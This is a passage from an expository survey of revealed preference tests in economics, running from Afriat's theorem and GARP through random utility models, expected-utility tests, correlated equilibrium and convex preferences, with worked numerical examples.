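*Afriat and arbitrage* (Beggs, 2021) also uses the separating hyperplane theorem, starting from the idea that a rational consumer should not be open to arbitrage, meaning trades that extract a sure profit from her. *Afriat from MaxMin* (Geanakoplos, 2013) uses the minimax theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Geanakoplos presents this as a way of restoring Afriat's original method of proof, which had broken down over ties. The minimax theorem, separating hyperplanes and linear-programming duality are closely related, so it isn't surprising that each can be used to prove Afriat's theorem. For someone testing data, the duality proof and the proof by negative cycles are more useful, because they show what a certificate looks like and how to compute a solution.

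He and Hu's argument also shows, more clearly than the earlier proofs, that whether the inequalities have a solution depends only on the *signs* of the a_ij. We can therefore replace the numbers with any others that have the same signs. He and Hu replace every positive a_ij with n/(n + 1), every negative one with −1/(n + 1) and every zero with 0. With these numbers every λ can be 1, and the data satisfy GARP exactly when some φ's satisfy φ_j − φ_i ≤ ã_ij for all i and j, where ã_ij is the replacement number. This works because a cycle that passes GARP either consists of zeros or has at least one positive arrow and at most n − 1 negative ones, in which case its sum is at least n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is positive.

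For the consistent record, ã12 = −1/3 and ã21 = 2/3, and φ = (0, −1/3) is a solution. For the record that fails, ã12 and ã21 are both −1/3, so they add up to −2/3. For bread, cheese and wine, the numbers around the cycle add up to −3/4.

Multiplying He and Hu's numbers by n + 1 gives n, −1 and 0. Teo and Vohra's simplified map, which already tested GARP without any λ, uses −1 and 0 as its lengths. He and Hu's version puts every pair of days into a single system whose φ's fit between 0 and 1. This is convenient for the problem they designed it for, finding the largest set of purchases that passes when the full record fails. Building a utility function still requires the λ's.

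### How long the check takes

Checking every cycle is feasible only for short records, since 50 purchases have more than 10^62 cycles that visit every purchase. Varian's method avoids listing the cycles. It first marks each pair i, j with a_ij ≤ 0. It then takes each day k in turn and marks the pair i, j whenever the pairs i, k and k, j are both marked. At the end, the marked pairs are those connected by a chain of revealed preferences of any length. The data violate GARP if some marked pair i, j has a_ji < 0.

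For the three-day record, the initial marks are 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1. Combining 1–2 and 2–3 through day 2 adds the mark 1–3. Since a31 = −1, the test finds the violation.

There are n choices each for i, j and k, so the work grows with the cube of the number of purchases, written O(n³). For 50 purchases, that is about 125,000 elementary steps. Computing the a_ij first takes work proportional to n² times the number of goods.

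To construct a utility function from data that satisfy GARP, the analyst also needs the φ's and λ's. Diewert had proposed finding them by solving a linear programme, which Fostel and colleagues considered burdensome. Varian's algorithm takes O(n³) steps, but has to treat each group of connected observations together. Fostel and colleagues' induction also takes O(n³) steps and produces the numbers one day at a time. If there are no ties, it needs only O(n²) steps once the a_ij are known. When the data fail, it returns a cycle that violates GARP. Teo and Vohra's test takes O(n³) steps with standard algorithms for negative cycles, and they mention a more sophisticated algorithm that takes O(n^2.5).

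### Many utility functions fit the same purchases

As mentioned earlier, any ranking of the bundles fits if, at each purchase, the shopper couldn't have afforded any of the others. Two purchases are enough to see this. Take p1 = (2, 1) and x1 = (1, 4), then p2 = (1, 2) and x2 = (4, 1). She spent 6 each day, mostly on the cheaper good, and the other bundle would have cost 9, so a12 = a21 = 3. The Afriat inequalities are

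φ2 ≤ φ1 + 3λ1
φ1 ≤ φ2 + 3λ2.

With λ1 = λ2 = 1, both φ = (1, 0) and φ = (0, 1) are solutions. Afriat's formula turns the first into a utility function under which she prefers x1 to x2, and the second into one under which she prefers x2 to x1. Both explain her purchases perfectly. We can make the gap between the φ's as large as we like by raising the λ's enough.

Fostel and colleagues prove the general result with Afriat's simple induction. Since every a_ij with i ≠ j is positive, we can add the days in any order and set each new φ below all the earlier ones. The order we choose becomes the ranking.

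Ties also allow more than one ranking to fit the same data. For the three purchases in Polisson and Renou's example, the utilities ¾, ½ and 0 put the first bundle above the second. Dziewulski and colleagues' levels give φ = (0, 0, −2) and λ = (1, 1, 2) for the same purchases, which makes the shopper indifferent between the two. On the first day, the second bundle would have cost exactly what she paid, so both rankings fit. The utility functions that fit the data all agree only on rankings that follow from chains of revealed preference, such as x1 over x2 in the consistent record. An analyst who wants to predict what she would do at new prices, or to judge whether a price change made her worse off, has to work with the whole set of these functions, because the one that the formula produces depends on which solution the computer finds.

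## Choice frequencies and random preferences, 1959 to 2021

Afriat's theorem tests the choices of one shopper over time. Often the analyst has only frequencies, such as the share of customers who took tea over coffee. If customers' tastes differ, the unknown is the share of people who hold each possible ranking of the drinks, and the analyst tests whether some set of shares would reproduce the frequencies. The method for doing this first appeared in a problem about beliefs, where the unknown was also a set of probabilities.

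### When a ranking of events comes from a probability

Suppose someone can say which of any two events is more likely, but gives no numbers. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti listed simple conditions that her ranking must meet if a probability lies behind it. The main one is that adding the same new outcomes to both events never changes a comparison. If she thinks rain is more likely than snow, she must think "rain or fog" is more likely than "snow or fog". De Finetti asked whether every ranking that meets his conditions comes from a probability. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg used an example with five outcomes to show that some do not.

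A version in whole numbers gives the outcomes a, b, c, d and e the weights 39, 9, 20, 29 and 60, and ranks events by total weight. The ranking includes these comparisons:

| Likelier event | Weight | Less likely event | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 39 | b or d | 38 |
| c or d | 49 | a or b | 48 |
| b or e | 69 | a or d | 68 |
| c or e | 80 | a, b or d | 77 |

No other event has a weight between 77 and 80, so we can swap the two events in the last line without changing the rest of the ranking. De Finetti's condition still holds because the two events share no outcome and together include all five, so no outcome can be added to both or removed from both. But the four likelier events now contain a, b and d twice each and c and e once each, and so do the four less likely ones. Adding up the four comparisons would make a sum of probabilities greater than itself, so no probabilities can produce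 this ranking.

In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave the general condition the form that later authors mostly used. The probabilities of the outcomes are the unknowns, and each comparison is a linear inequality in them. By Farkas' lemma, a probability fits the ranking unless there is a list of comparisons, possibly with repeats, in which every outcome appears equally often on both sides and at least one comparison is strict. The requirements that rule out such lists are called *cancellation conditions*, a name that Conder and Slinko trace to a 1971 textbook on measurement. Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, describes Scott's technique as basically "solving finite sets of inequalities". As with cycles of purchases, checking short lists is not enough, because the length required grows with the number of outcomes.

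### Frequencies as a mixture of rankings

In 1960 Henry Block and Jacob Marschak asked when choice frequencies could come from people who each have a fixed ranking of the options. A *random utility model* describes such a population. It also describes one person whose ranking varies from occasion to occasion, as long as the menu doesn't affect which ranking she has.

With three options there are six rankings. Write abc for the ranking that puts a first and c last. The table has a 1 wherever a ranking produces the choice on the left:

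| Choice | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a from {a, b} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b from {b, c} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c from {a, c} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers form a matrix A. Let π list the observed frequencies of the three choices and ν the unknown shares of the six rankings. The model holds if

Aν = π for some ν ≥ 0 whose entries add up to 1.

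Suppose that people choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each with frequency 0.8. These frequencies add up to 2.4. Each column of the table adds up to at most 2, because no ranking is consistent with all three choices. An average of numbers that are at most 2 can't be 2.4, so no mixture of rankings produces these frequencies. The certificate is the vector of weights (1, 1, 1), with one weight for each choice.

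If the frequencies were all 0.6 instead, their sum would be 1.8, and a mixture of rankings would produce them. One such mixture gives abc, bca and cab a share of 4/15 each and the other three rankings 1/15 each, so each choice has frequency 4/15 + 4/15 + 1/15 = 0.6. Most people then prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a, although every individual has a consistent ranking. A cycle in majority choices therefore refutes the model only if the majorities are large enough.

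### The axiom of revealed stochastic preference

Farkas' lemma turns the example into a general test. Each equation in Aν = π is a pair of opposite inequalities. Subtracting the weight on one from the weight on the other gives a single weight w for the row, which may be negative. The rows ν ≥ 0 can cancel any negative number in wA but no positive one. So either a suitable ν exists, or some w satisfies

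wA ≤ 0 and w·π > 0.

These weights describe a bet on what a chooser will do. Each weight in w is the amount the bet pays if she makes the corresponding choice, except the weight on the requirement that the shares add up to 1, which is the entry fee. The vector wA lists what the bet would earn from each ranking. In the example, the bet pays 1 for each of the three choices and costs 2 to enter. The bet isn't profitable under any ranking, but with the observed frequencies it earns 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 on average. A mixture of rankings can't earn more than the best ranking in it, so the frequencies don't come from a mixture.

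Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter stated the condition as an axiom. A *trial* consists of a menu and some of its options, and it succeeds if the chooser takes one of those options. The *axiom of revealed stochastic preference* requires that, for every finite list of trials, possibly with repeats, the observed probabilities of success add up to no more than the largest number of successes that a single ranking can achieve.

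Published proofs that this axiom is sufficient had taken several pages or relied on a chain of intermediate results. Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, found one that fits into a paragraph:

1. Only the number of times each choice appears in the list matters. The axiom therefore says that t·π ≤ max t·r for every list t of nonnegative whole numbers, where r runs over the columns of A, with a row for every option on every menu.
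2. Multiplying both sides by a positive number extends the inequality from whole numbers to fractions, and taking limits extends it to all nonnegative numbers.
3. It also extends to negative numbers. On every menu the frequencies add up to 1, and so do the entries of each column. Adding the same constant to all of t therefore raises both sides equally, and a large enough constant makes every entry nonnegative.
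4. Now no weights of any sign give π a higher total than every column. By the separating hyperplane theorem, π is an average of the columns.

Stoye points out that the proof doesn't depend on the columns coming from rankings. They could be any finite set of behaviours that a theory permits, so the same axiom can test whether the members of a population each follow some other theory. He also extends the result to people who may choose several options at once, or none. Each combination of options must then count as a separate choice. An earlier form of the axiom, based only on whether the choice fell within a given set, is too weak for this case.

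A finite number of bets is enough for any given collection of menus. With choices from pairs and at most five options, checking three options at a time is enough, as in the example. But for larger problems, nobody has a practical way to list all the necessary bets.

### Block–Marschak polynomials

There is an explicit list of inequalities if the analyst sees choices from every possible menu. Let p(x, D) be the frequency with which people choose x from menu D. For every menu D and option x on it, the *Block–Marschak polynomial* is

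q(x, D) = Σ (−1)^|E∖D| p(x, E),

where the sum covers every menu E that contains D, and |E∖D| is the number of options that E adds. In a random utility model, q(x, D) is the share of people who rank x above everything else in D and below everything outside D. A share can't be negative, so every q must be at least 0. Block and Marschak proved this much in 1960, and in 1978 the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that the condition is also sufficient.

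For example, suppose that 50% of people choose a from {a, b, c}, 30% choose b and 20% choose c. In pairs, 60% choose a over b, 60% choose b over c and 70% choose a over c. People who choose a when c is absent but not when c is present must have the ranking cab, so their share is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The other rankings follow in the same way:

| Ranking | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 0.6 − 0.3 | 0.3 |
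| acb | 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.2 |
| bac | 0.7 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| bca | 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.1 |
| cab | 0.6 − 0.5 | 0.1 |
| cba | 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.1 |

If adding c to the menu had raised a's share from 0.6 to 0.65, the share of the ranking cab would have been −0.05, so no mixture of rankings can produce such an increase. Marketing researchers look for this kind of effect when they add an unattractive decoy to a menu.

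With more options, the polynomials no longer give each ranking's share directly, and several mixtures may fit. Samuel Fiorini's 2004 proof of Falmagne's theorem shows how to construct one. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, describe the mixture as a flow through a network. The network has a point for every set of options, and each arrow adds one option to a set. A route from the empty set to the full set adds the options from worst to best, so it represents a ranking. The number q(x, D) is the flow along the arrow that adds x to form D. If no q is negative, these numbers form a flow of one unit from the empty set to the full set. To find the rankings' shares, we repeatedly pick a route whose arrows all have positive flow and subtract the smallest flow on the route from each of its arrows. The amount subtracted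 is that ranking's share.

Few datasets include every menu. When some are missing, the analyst can treat their choice frequencies as unknowns and check whether any values satisfy all the inequalities. The problem remains linear but becomes much larger.

### From options to household budgets

A household survey usually interviews different families every year, so the analyst can't test whether any one family satisfies GARP. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, test whether the surveys could have come from a population in which every family satisfies GARP. They assume the distribution of tastes stays the same from year to year.

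A family can choose among infinitely many bundles, but revealed preference depends only on which of the other years' budgets could have paid for the bundle it bought. Each year's budget can therefore be divided into *patches*, so that the same other budgets could have paid for every bundle in a patch. A type of family is a choice of one patch on each budget, and the columns of A represent the types whose choices contain no revealed preference cycle. The frequencies π are consistent with the theory if and only if Aν = π for some ν ≥ 0, where ν gives the share of families of each type. These shares add up to 1 because the frequencies on each budget do.

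Suppose that families have 9 to spend in each of two years, and that the prices of bread and cheese are (2, 1) in the first year and (1, 2) in the second. A family that buys more than 3 loaves in the first year could have bought the same bundle in the second year for less than 9. Likewise, a family that buys more than 3 cheeses in the second year could have bought that bundle in the first year for less than 9. No family with stable tastes does both, so if all families have stable tastes, the share that buys more than 3 loaves in the first year and the share that buys more than 3 cheeses in the second can't add up to more than 1. If the shares were 60% and 50%, at least 10% of families would have violated GARP, although we couldn't tell from the survey which ones.

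Comparing pairs of years isn't enough when there are more than two goods. At the bread, cheese and wine prices used earlier, suppose that 80% of families buy x1 on day 1, 80% buy x2 on day 2 and 80% buy x3 on day 3. The rest always buy something they couldn't have afforded on either of the other days. Every pair of days passes the test. But the three purchases form a cycle, so a family with stable tastes can make at most two of them. The three frequencies can therefore add up to at most 2, and here they again add up to 2.4.

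### Frequencies estimated with error

Survey frequencies are estimates. Even if every family is consistent, sampling error may push the estimated frequencies slightly outside the *cone*, the set of all Aν with ν ≥ 0. Kitamura and Stoye measure how far outside they are:

J = N × min over ν ≥ 0 of (π̂ − Aν)′Ω(π̂ − Aν),

where π̂ is the estimate, N the number of observations, and Ω a diagonal matrix that sets the importance of each frequency. If J is 0, the estimates fit the theory exactly. Otherwise the analyst has to judge whether chance alone could have produced so large a J.

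They do this by resampling the data many times and recalculating J. The typical size of J depends on how many of the cone's faces lie close to the true frequencies, but computing the faces from the columns of A, which are the cone's edges, is impractical in large problems. So before resampling, they shrink the cone a little by giving every type a small positive share. This treats the nearby faces as if the true frequencies lay exactly on them, and keeps the test from rejecting a true theory too often. In simulations with three budgets, 1,000 observations on each and true frequencies on the boundary of the cone, a test designed to reject 5% of the time did so in 5.2% to 5.8% of cases.

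They applied the test to 26,341 observations from the UK Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999, using households with a car and at least one child. They divided spending into three, four or five kinds of goods and tested blocks of seven consecutive years, and also blocks of eight years for three goods. They used household income to correct for the possibility that families with different tastes may also spend different amounts. The estimated frequencies were usually outside the cone, but never by a statistically significant amount. The smallest p-value in 75 tests was 0.13.

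One reason for the many small violations is that two similar budgets can cross. In the block for 1984 to 1991, two shares that should add up to at most 1 added up to 1.006. If tastes change smoothly with prices, the true sum for two similar budgets that cross is just below 1, and a small error in either estimate is enough to push the estimated sum above 1.

The 75 passes are weaker evidence for rational households than they seem, because the blocks overlap and real spending grew. Later budgets often contained all of the earlier ones, so few choices could have contradicted the theory. In the three-good test for 1993 to 1999, only one pair of budgets crossed, and the theory excluded one of the four possible types of family.

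### Too many columns

With n options there are n! rankings, so 10 options give about 3.6 million columns and 25 give more than 10^25. Tests on household budgets also need large matrices. The largest in the British tests had 336,467 columns, for seven years and five goods. Smeulders (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, estimated that 15 years and five goods could give as many as 4 × 10^22 types in a related model where consumers have preferences over prices.

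The best mixture never needs more types than there are frequencies to fit. *Column generation*, a standard technique for very large linear programmes, uses this fact by adding columns (here, types) only when they help. Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock (2021), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, adapted it to this test. The procedure alternates between two problems. The first finds the mixture of the current types that comes closest to the data. The second uses the remaining errors as the payoffs of a bet, and looks for a type that would earn more than the current mixture does. The procedure adds that type to the list and repeats, stopping when no such type exists, because then no other type can bring the mixture closer to the data.

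In the three-option example with frequencies (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), we can start with the rankings abc and bca:

1. Their closest mixture is half of each, which gives the frequencies (0.5, 1, 0.5). The errors are (0.3, −0.2, 0.3).
2. With these payoffs the mixture earns 0.15 − 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.1. The ranking cab earns 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, more than any other, so we add it.
3. The closest mixture now has a third of each ranking and gives (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The errors are 2/15 each.
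4. The mixture earns 4/15, and so does each of its three rankings. The other three earn 2/15, so we stop.

The procedure used three of the six rankings. The final errors are proportional to (1, 1, 1), the certificate we found before. The errors give a certificate whenever the data lie outside the set of mixtures, because the line from the closest mixture to the data gives the payoffs of a bet that refutes the theory.

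Finding the best type for a given bet is a hard problem. Smeulders first tries a quick method that inserts the years into an ordering one at a time, and solves the problem exactly only if that finds nothing. He also stops each resampling as soon as he can tell whether its J will be above or below the observed one. Together these measures cut the average time for a ten-year, three-good test from 103 seconds to 27. When Smeulders and colleagues repeated the first four seven-year tests of the British survey, they obtained p-values of 0.35, 0.13, 0.18 and 0.22, close to the original 0.38, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.24.

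Fiorini's network makes the search for the best type much faster. A bet pays each ranking the sum of the amounts along its route, so the best ranking is the most profitable route from the empty set to the full set. Chang and colleagues find it by working through the sets in order of size and keeping only the best route to each. With 25 options there are about 34 million sets to visit instead of 10^25 rankings, and a graphics processor can handle many at once. A test of 25 options took 25 minutes and would have taken 57 hours with earlier methods. They also built a network for household budgets, and tested all 25 years of the British survey together in 49 seconds instead of 9.6 hours. The p-value was 0.501, so the test doesn't reject the theory on the longer record either.

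The test can reject when there are enough data. Chang and colleagues asked two AI models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to choose among 18 watches, 2,000 times from each of 8,807 menus. Both p-values were zero to three decimal places. The distance from the choice frequencies to the nearest mixture of rankings was equivalent to moving about ten percentage points from one watch to another on every menu for GPT-6 Luna, and about five for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

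The faster method still stores a number for every set of options, so memory limits it to about 35 options on the computer they used. They prove that deciding whether frequencies come from a mixture of rankings is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast for every large problem.

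## Where the method carries over and where linearity fails, 1983 to 2026

Farkas' lemma works by adding up inequalities, so each unknown has to appear on its own, multiplied at most by a number from the data. The courier's effort costs, Afriat's φ's and λ's, and the shares of the six rankings all appear this way. Many theories contain products of unknowns, and the analyst then has to restate the conditions as linear inequalities or do without the lemma.

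The theory of choice under uncertainty has examples of both kinds. Suppose an investor buys claims on states, where a claim on state s pays 1 unit of money if s occurs and nothing otherwise. On occasion i she buys x_is claims on state s at price p_is each. She maximises *expected utility* if each purchase is the best she can afford according to

μ_1 u(x_1) + μ_2 u(x_2) + …,

where μ_s is her probability of state s and u is her utility of money. If u is concave, she dislikes risk, and her best purchase satisfies

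μ_s u′(x_is) = λ_i p_is.

Here u′ is the extra utility from one more unit of money in that state, and λ_i is the value of one more unit in her budget, as in Afriat's theorem. (If she buys no claims on a state, the left side may be smaller than the right.)

Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, credits Varian in 1983 and Green and Srivastava in 1986 with the Afriat inequalities for this theory:

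φ_jt ≤ φ_is + λ_i (p_is/μ_s)(x_jt − x_is).

The test now has an unknown utility for each amount of money instead of each bundle. If the analyst knows the probabilities, for example because the states are the two sides of a fair coin, the inequalities are linear and Farkas' lemma applies. If only the investor knows her probabilities, the inequalities contain the ratio λ_i/μ_s of two unknowns, so they are not linear.

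### Two unknowns multiplied

Write m_s for 1/μ_s, so that the ratio becomes the product λ_i m_s, and suppose the data required

λ_1 m_1 = 1 and λ_1 m_2 = 2,
λ_2 m_1 = 1 and λ_2 m_2 = 3.

The first line makes m_2 twice m_1, and the second makes it three times m_1, so there is no solution. But no weighted sum of these equations gives a contradiction, because each contains a product that appears in none of the others and so cannot cancel. An analyst who treated the four products as separate unknowns would accept the values 1, 2, 1 and 3, which amounts to letting the investor change her beliefs between purchases.

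Multiplying the equations does expose the contradiction. They give (λ_1 m_1)(λ_2 m_2) = 3 and (λ_1 m_2)(λ_2 m_1) = 2, but both left-hand sides equal λ_1 λ_2 m_1 m_2.

### Taking logarithms

Logarithms turn products into sums, so Farkas' lemma can find contradictions of this kind. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, rewrote the condition for the investor's best purchase as

log μ_s + log u′(x_is) = log λ_i + log p_is,

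which is linear in the logarithms of the unknowns. Concavity adds only that a larger amount of money has a marginal utility no higher than a smaller one, and taking logarithms preserves such comparisons.

A certificate is now a list of pairs of amounts in which the left amount is larger than the right one. Every state and every purchase must appear on the left as often as on the right, so that the μ's and λ's cancel. The *strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility* requires that, for every such list, the product of the prices of the left amounts is no greater than the product of the prices of the right amounts. Echenique and Saito prove that the data are consistent with a concave u and some probabilities if and only if they satisfy this axiom.

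In one of their examples, an investor buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 2), and then (8, 0) at prices (1, 1). She satisfies GARP, because (8, 0) would have cost 8 the first time, when she spent 6. Now compare the amounts state by state:

- For state 1 she bought 8 the second time and 2 the first, so u′(8) ≤ u′(2). Multiplying by μ_1 gives λ_2 ≤ λ_1.
- For state 2 she bought 2 the first time and nothing the second, so u′(2) ≤ u′(0). Multiplying by μ_2 gives 2λ_1 ≤ λ_2.

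Together these give 2λ_1 ≤ λ_1, impossible for positive λ_1, whatever her probabilities were. In the axiom's terms, the prices of the left amounts multiply to 2 and those of the right amounts to 1. Echenique and Saito show that someone who thinks the two states equally likely, and judges a purchase only by the probability of each amount of money, could still have made these choices. She could not, however, have made them by maximizing the expected value of a concave utility.

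The proof has a difficulty that Afriat's does not. Turning a certificate into a list of pairs requires whole-number weights, and these are guaranteed only if the coefficients are rational. The logarithms of prices usually aren't. Echenique and Saito therefore prove the theorem for prices whose logarithms are rational, and show that any data satisfying the axiom can be approximated by such data. The solutions for the approximating data may grow without bound, so they can't take the limit and instead apply a version of Farkas' lemma a second time.

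Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization*, treated the case in which the analyst knows the probabilities, which may differ between purchases. Dividing each price by its probability leaves the λ's as the only unknowns, and each inequality involves two of them. For purchases i and j, let L(i, j) be the largest ratio of an adjusted price from i to one from j, among the pairs in which the amount from i exceeds the amount from j. The data pass if the product of the L's around every cycle of purchases is below 1. To find the λ's, they take the largest product of L's along any chain from a starting purchase and include a small factor to keep the inequalities strict. This is the shortest-route argument from Afriat's theorem with multiplication in place of addition.

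Taking logarithms also works for choices over time. If a consumer values a payment at date t by δ^t u(x_t), with an unknown discount factor δ of at most 1, the logarithm of δ^t is t times the logarithm of δ. Echenique's survey gives the resulting axiom, in which the sum of the dates on the left must be at least the sum of the dates on the right.

Taking logarithms does not make the problem linear when each state involves several goods instead of an amount of money. Concavity is then equivalent to cyclical monotonicity, a condition on sums that is no longer linear after taking logarithms. For money, the test is practical because it can be done with a linear programme. It is also much stricter than GARP. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found that most of their subjects maximised some utility function but not subjective expected utility.

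### Checking a finite grid

Both logarithmic tests assume that the investor dislikes risk, so someone who maximises expected utility but enjoys an occasional gamble may fail them. *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty* (Polisson, Quah and Renou, 2020) drops this assumption. Its test lists every amount of money the investor ever bought for any state, adds zero, and forms the grid of all bundles made up of these amounts. The data are consistent with expected utility if and only if some increasing utility numbers for the listed amounts give each purchase at least as much expected utility as every grid point she could afford, and more than every grid point that cost less than she spent. When the probabilities are known, these conditions form a finite system of linear inequalities.

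The grid is enough because rounding each amount in an affordable bundle down to the nearest one on the list gives a grid point that she could also afford. If we give every amount of money the utility of its rounded value, the original bundle is worth no more than the grid point, which is worth no more than her purchase. This utility function rises in steps, and the rest of the proof replaces it with a continuous, strictly increasing one.

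In an earlier version, Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017) show that a single purchase can refute expected utility theory. An investor buys 1 claim on heads of a fair coin at price 1 and 2 claims on tails at price 2. The grid contains (2, 1), which has the same expected utility but would have cost 4 instead of 5, so her purchase can't have been the best. GARP can't reject a single purchase, because it compares only observed bundles.

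They also work through the purchases (2, 4), (6, 1) and (4, 3), made from three different budgets. The amounts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 give 36 grid points, but each purchase has to be compared with only two of them. The other affordable alternatives can be ignored because another affordable grid point has at least as much in both states. If the states are equally likely, utilities of 0, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9 for these amounts satisfy all six comparisons. This utility function isn't concave, since the second unit of money adds more utility than the first.

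If the probabilities are unknown, the system contains products of unknown probabilities and unknown utilities, so it is no longer linear. With two states, Polisson and colleagues fix the probability of the first at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and run at most 99 linear tests. If any test succeeds, the data are consistent with the theory, but if all of them fail, a probability between two of these values might still work.

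### Eliminating the unknowns from polynomials

The analyst may not see individual purchases. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, asked whether data on market prices, each household's income and the total amounts of goods could refute the theory that every household maximises a stable utility function and markets clear. Each household's Afriat inequalities then multiply its unknown λ's by its unknown purchases, so they are no longer linear.

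Brown and Matzkin used the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, by which a finite procedure can remove the unknowns from any finite system of polynomial inequalities, leaving only conditions on the data. *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies* (Brown 1997) gives the example of a quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0, which has a real solution exactly when b² − 4ac ≥ 0, a condition that does not contain x.

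The procedure has three possible outcomes: no data satisfy the system, all data do, or the data must meet some conditions. Its running time grows doubly exponentially in the worst case, but we can learn whether the theory is testable without running the procedure. One consistent record and one inconsistent record are enough to rule out the first two outcomes.

An invented village with two households shows how data on prices, total quantities and household spending can either rule out stable tastes or be consistent with them. Suppose that in the first year loaves cost 2 and cheeses 1, and the village has 10 loaves and 1 cheese. In the second year loaves cost 1 and cheeses 2, and the village has 1 loaf and 10 cheeses. One household spends 9 each year. In the first year it bought at most 1 cheese, so it bought at least 4 loaves, and its bundle would have cost at most 6 at the second year's prices.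 Likewise, its second bundle would have cost at most 6 at the first year's prices. Each year the household could have bought the other year's bundle for less than it spent, so it violated GARP however the village divided its food. If the village had had 10 of each good in both years, this household could have bought 3 of each every year and the other household 7 of each, which is consistent with stable tastes.

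This result surprised economists because earlier theorems had suggested that equilibrium theory places no restrictions on market prices. Those theorems hold each household's resources fixed, whereas Brown and Matzkin let them vary. But Brown reports a result with Chris Shannon that finite data can't refute the theory's further claims that the equilibrium is locally unique and that prices return to it after a small disturbance.

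Changing the question can make a linear test nonlinear. Chambers and Echenique (2022), in *Empirical Welfare Economics*, ask whether a proposed division of goods could be efficient for some tastes that fit each household's past purchases. A division is efficient if no other division would make someone better off and nobody worse off. This requires a common list of prices at which each household would choose its share. The prices are unknown, and they multiply each household's λ, which is also unknown. Rescaling each household's utility sets that λ to 1 and makes the system linear. With two proposed divisions there are two such products per household, and rescaling removes only one. Two divisions may each pass the test even though no tastes that fit the purchases make both efficient.

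### Betting against the players of a game

A similar choice arises in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently, so the probability of each outcome is a product of unknowns. A *correlated equilibrium* drops independence. It assigns a probability to each outcome so that a player told only her own part of the outcome can't gain by doing something else. The players' payoffs are known numbers, so these conditions are linear in the probabilities. In 1990 Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle interpreted the dual weights as the stakes of an outside bettor.

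Two drivers meet at a crossing, and each receives these payoffs:

| | Other stops | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| She stops | 4 | 1 |
| She goes | 5 | 0 |

A driver who stops reveals that she doesn't expect to do better by going, so she should accept a small bet, valid only if she stops, that pays her the payoff from stopping minus the payoff from going. She loses 1 if the other driver stops and wins 1 if he goes. A driver who goes should accept the opposite bet, winning 1 if the other stops and losing 1 if he goes. The bettor chooses a stake for each bet and tries to make a profit whatever the drivers do.

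The bettor cannot win in every outcome, because if one driver stops and the other goes, both drivers win their bets against him. A traffic light that sends each driver through half the time is a correlated equilibrium, and under it he loses every bet he has staked. By Farkas' lemma, any game has either a correlated equilibrium or a set of stakes with which the bettor wins in every outcome, but not both.

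Nau and McCardle proved that no finite game allows such stakes, so a correlated equilibrium always exists. For any stakes, each player can mix her actions so that the bettor's average winnings from her are zero. They also used duality to show that if an outcome has zero probability in every correlated equilibrium, some set of stakes wins money when that outcome occurs and never loses. For example, if each player always gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, the bettor can win 1 from everyone who cooperates, so he wins money in every outcome except mutual defection.

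### When convexity is no longer free

Afriat's theorem guarantees that a concave utility function can explain any data that pass GARP, but this depends on straight budget lines. Suppose a household has 6 to spend on electricity and water. The first three units of each cost 1 apiece, and any further units cost 3 apiece. One month it buys 4 units of electricity and no water, and the next month the reverse. Each bundle costs exactly 6, so the household may like them equally and the data pass GARP. But if preferences are convex, a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. The mixture (2, 2) costs only 4, so a household that prefers more to less must like it strictly less than either purchase, which means its preferences can't be convex.

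Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for a convex preference to fit the data. If such a preference exists, any finite list of alternatives has a worst member, and every mixture of the list is at least as good as that member. The list can be enlarged by adding its mixtures, then anything the data reveal to be at least as good as one of them, and repeating both steps. Everything in the enlarged set is still at least as good as the worst member. The list has the *separating property* if the data don't reveal some member of it to be strictly better than anything in the enlarged set, so that this member could be the worst. A convex preference fits the data if and only if every finite list has this property.

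Checking every list would take up to 2^n checks for n alternatives. Quah and Tang need at most n, where n is the number of alternatives that the data reveal to be strictly better than something:

1. Start with the list of all n alternatives and build its enlarged set.
2. Remove every alternative that could be the worst, because it isn't revealed strictly better than anything in the set.
3. Repeat with the shorter list. If it becomes empty, the data pass. If a round removes nothing, they fail.

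For the household, the enlarged set contains (2, 2), which is strictly worse than both purchases, so the first round removes nothing. When the data pass the test, the enlarged sets from successive rounds are convex and nested. Ranking each alternative by the smallest set that contains it gives a convex preference that fits the data. To also require that more is always better, Quah and Tang add the comparisons this implies, and they still need to check only the purchases.

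Assuming convex preferences still adds no testable restriction if the bundles outside each budget form a convex set. Budgets with bulk discounts have this property because further units get cheaper. GARP is then enough for convex preferences to explain the purchases, even if there are infinitely many. When unit prices rise with quantity, as in the example, GARP may not be enough.

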